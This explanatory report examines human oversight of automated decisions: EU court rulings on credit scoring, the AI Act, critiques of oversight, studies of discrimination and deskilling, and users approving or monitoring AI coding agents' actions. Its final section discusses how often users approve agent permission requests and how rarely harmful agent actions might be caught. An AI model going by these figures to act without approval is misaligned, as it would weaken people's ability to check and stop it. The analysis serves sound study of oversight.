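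Official guidance is still incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are non-binding and cover which systems count as high-risk. The Commission is to issue separate guidelines on the requirements, including oversight. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) found that in May 2026 three of the planned technical standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were available in draft and most of the others were still in preparation. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

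### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already limits what a bank can leave to a model. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

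In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice narrowed a loophole created by the word "solely" in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). Until then, a bank seemed able to avoid the rule easily by putting an employee between the score and the refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score on a woman, and the lender then refused her credit. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

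The court held that the agency makes an automated decision when it produces the score if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every instance. If only the lender's step had counted as a decision, the applicant would have faced a gap in protection, because the lender didn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency would have had no duty to explain a decision.

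The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a percentage alone would be a poor test. If an officer agrees with 97 of the model's 100 refusals, she may have read each file and found the model right, or she may have clicked through them and stopped only at three that looked odd. Investigators would need to know how long she spent, what she could see and whether she could realistically have decided otherwise. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on this part of the GDPR, treats a decision as "solely" automated if it lacks meaningful human intervention.

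SCHUFA was also a separate company from the lender. When a lender uses its own model, a court can ask more directly whether the officer's part in the decision was meaningful. If it wasn't, what the lender calls approval before action is legally closer to full automation.

### What the bank has to explain

The second ruling, Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), came in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court had to decide what that means.

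The court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

That suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. The words "actually applied" also imply that the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made. If a loan applicant's postcode had produced his score, a written rationale about his debts would not be enough, however well he understood it.

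A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The company can't simply refuse to explain, as SCHUFA had done.

Article 86 of the AI Act overlaps with the GDPR and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It may therefore be useful mainly for decisions with real human involvement, where an officer weighed the model's advice and decided herself.

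| Rule | Who receives something | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The bank | Instructions, accuracy and known limitations |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The officer who oversees the model | The means to understand, override and stop it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant | The model's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The applicant, if the decision is automated | The logic actually applied, and access to a human |

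An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on automated decisions in society, predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR right. The consumer organisation BEUC wants Article 86 to do more. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) judges an explanation by whether it lets people effectively challenge a decision. This standard is useful because it can be tested, for instance by giving applicants explanations of wrong refusals and counting how many spot the mistake.

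### Ben Green's objection

All these rules assume that a person in the right position can correct the machine. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and argued that the assumption is mostly false. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow an algorithm that may be inaccurate or unfair on the condition that a person oversees it.
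2. Experiments show that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations don't reliably help them.
3. The oversight therefore fails to remove the flaws that made it necessary.
4. It nevertheless makes the algorithm look acceptable, so an agency adopts a system it would otherwise have had to reject, and the employee takes the blame for its errors.

Experiments since 2022 have been fairly consistent with the second step. The fourth is harder to test because it depends on what an agency would have done without the promise of oversight. If the agency would have bought the software anyway, oversight adds an imperfect check, which may be better than none.

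Green would move the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could turn it down.

The AI Act only partly fits Green's description. It also requires risk management, sound data and adequate accuracy, and Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after those measures. But Article 14 doesn't require the provider to show that overseers catch any particular share of errors. A system with a clear display, an override button and a paragraph on automation bias could satisfy much of the article even if overseers hardly ever caught a mistake.

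### The conditions for oversight that works

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, accepts much of this diagnosis but not the conclusion. Its report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats as myths the beliefs that automation doesn't influence human judgement and that systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025). The report then describes what effective oversight needs.

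According to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025), operators need the power to override the system without fear of repercussions. They also need suitable expertise and the relevant information, in an interface they can understand. The experiments with puzzles about aliens suggest that operators need enough time too, since hurried people overrelied more when the advice came first.

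These conditions multiply rather than add up. In an invented example, a model makes 100 wrong recommendations:

errors corrected = errors × share reviewed × share noticed × share overridden

100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24

The officers have time to review 60% of the files, their information and training let them notice half the errors in those files, and they feel free to override the model in 80% of the cases where they notice one. They therefore correct 24 of every 100 errors. If the bank gave them complete authority to override the model, they would correct only 30, and the other 70 would still go through without more time and better information.

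In May 2026, the EDPS turned its advice into a *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026). The EDPS asks for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high, with documentation, training and technical safeguards. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the checklist is meant for EU institutions but is also useful to companies. A completed checklist shows that the conditions for oversight exist, but organisations would have to test reviewers with wrong recommendations to find out whether the oversight works.

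The Digital Omnibus has weakened one legal requirement that supports these conditions. The AI Act originally obliged organisations to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but under the amended version they need only take measures that support its development. Deployers of high-risk systems must still, under a separate duty, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but that duty doesn't mention the time these people need.

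### Professionals with a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers stop an AI from discriminating, which is one of the hopes behind Article 14. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment in which personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, others from a generic AI that discriminated. The researchers also held interviews and workshops.

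The 1,411 professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals' oversight didn't prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so they weren't simply deferring to it. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that presented the results, adds that oversight may perpetuate discrimination.

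This is strong evidence for Green's second step, because the participants were professionals and the sample was large. However, they made the decisions in an experiment. It compared two kinds of advice, so it can't show whether more time, better information or specific training would have helped.

More time per file might not have helped much, because discrimination is often invisible in a single file. Refusing a woman with high debts looks reasonable, and so does approving a man with similar debts if the officer sees his file three weeks later. If a model approved 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women, someone would need roughly 400 files from each group to have a good chance of distinguishing the gap from random variation. The officer sees one file at a time, but the bank has all of them and could run the comparison every month.

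So the bank would do better to test the model for discrimination itself, rather than rely on officers to detect it, and leave officers to look for errors they can spot in a file, such as a misread payslip. It should also test the final decisions, because officers can bring back a bias that the model doesn't have. There is little evidence on which arrangement is fairest, and Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions.

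### Can overseers lose the skill they need?

An officer can override a model only if she can judge an application without it. If years of the model's advice weaken that ability, a bank could meet every condition when it introduces the model but not later.

The best-known evidence for this worry is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the live video, but the doctors still performed some examinations without it. The researchers looked at examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, and compared the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

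| | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, without AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After the introduction, without AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After the introduction, with AI | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The unassisted detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did.

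The researchers suggest that regular use of AI had made the doctors less able to find adenomas without it. But the study was observational, and patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI was introduced, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors were also busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations compared with 795 before, and tired doctors may miss more.

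The last row of the table gives another reason for caution. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before it was introduced. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection, so something besides the doctors' skill probably changed. The association with AI exposure remained after adjustment for factors such as patients' age and sex, but the study couldn't adjust for differences that nobody had recorded.

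Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may have become used to the AI's marks and searched less actively without them, a change of habit that might reverse quickly. Either a lost skill or a changed habit would be a problem if the software failed. A randomised study could give stronger evidence by giving some doctors AI at every examination and others none, then testing both groups without it.

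Until someone runs such a study, a bank could have officers decide a random sample of applications without the model and track their accuracy over the years. This would keep the officers in practice and give the bank their unaided error rate, which it needs to set a sensible deferral rule.

### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents strain human oversight more than lending software does. An agent is a system, usually built on an LLM, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Many agents require the user's approval before each risky step, so the user acts as a human-in-the-loop dozens of times an hour.

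In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. This rate can't establish that users approve carelessly, though it is often taken as a sign that they do. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the user rejects 70. Rejecting at random would stop 0.7 harmful actions on average, while careful reading could stop all 10, and the approval rate would be 93% either way. To find out whether approval protects anyone, a company would have to plant harmful requests in a safe environment and count how many of them users reject.

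Many users stop approving each step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also by Anthropic, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They appear to have moved from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent and stopping it when necessary.

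This may be a sensible use of limited attention, since someone who watches the whole task can notice it going wrong even if each step looks harmless. But a veto works only for actions the user can stop in time or undo. The figures also come from the company that sells the agent, and people who had bad experiences may have stopped using it before they counted as experienced users.

When nobody approves the individual steps, people have to check the finished work instead, and there is also more of it to check. In July 2026, He and colleagues published a study of code review at a firm where AI had doubled output. The effect of that increase on review depends on whether reviewers' hours also double.

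For example, a reviewer might have 300 minutes a day to check 20 changes, two of which contain a serious fault. She spends 15 minutes on each change and catches 60% of the faults. If the number of changes doubles and the fault rate stays the same, she has three options within the same hours. The table uses an assumed catch rate of 40% for reviews half as long.

| | Faults | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
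| 20 changes, 15 minutes each | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 40 changes, 7.5 minutes each | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 40 changes, a random half reviewed for 15 minutes each | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 40 changes, the riskier half reviewed for 15 minutes each | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The last row assumes that the firm can identify a riskier half of the changes that contains three of the four faults. Even then, the reviewer misses nearly three times as many faults as before, although output has only doubled. A second reviewer would reduce the number missed to 1.6, the same rate per change as before the doubling, but the firm would have to pay for that reviewer out of what the AI saved.
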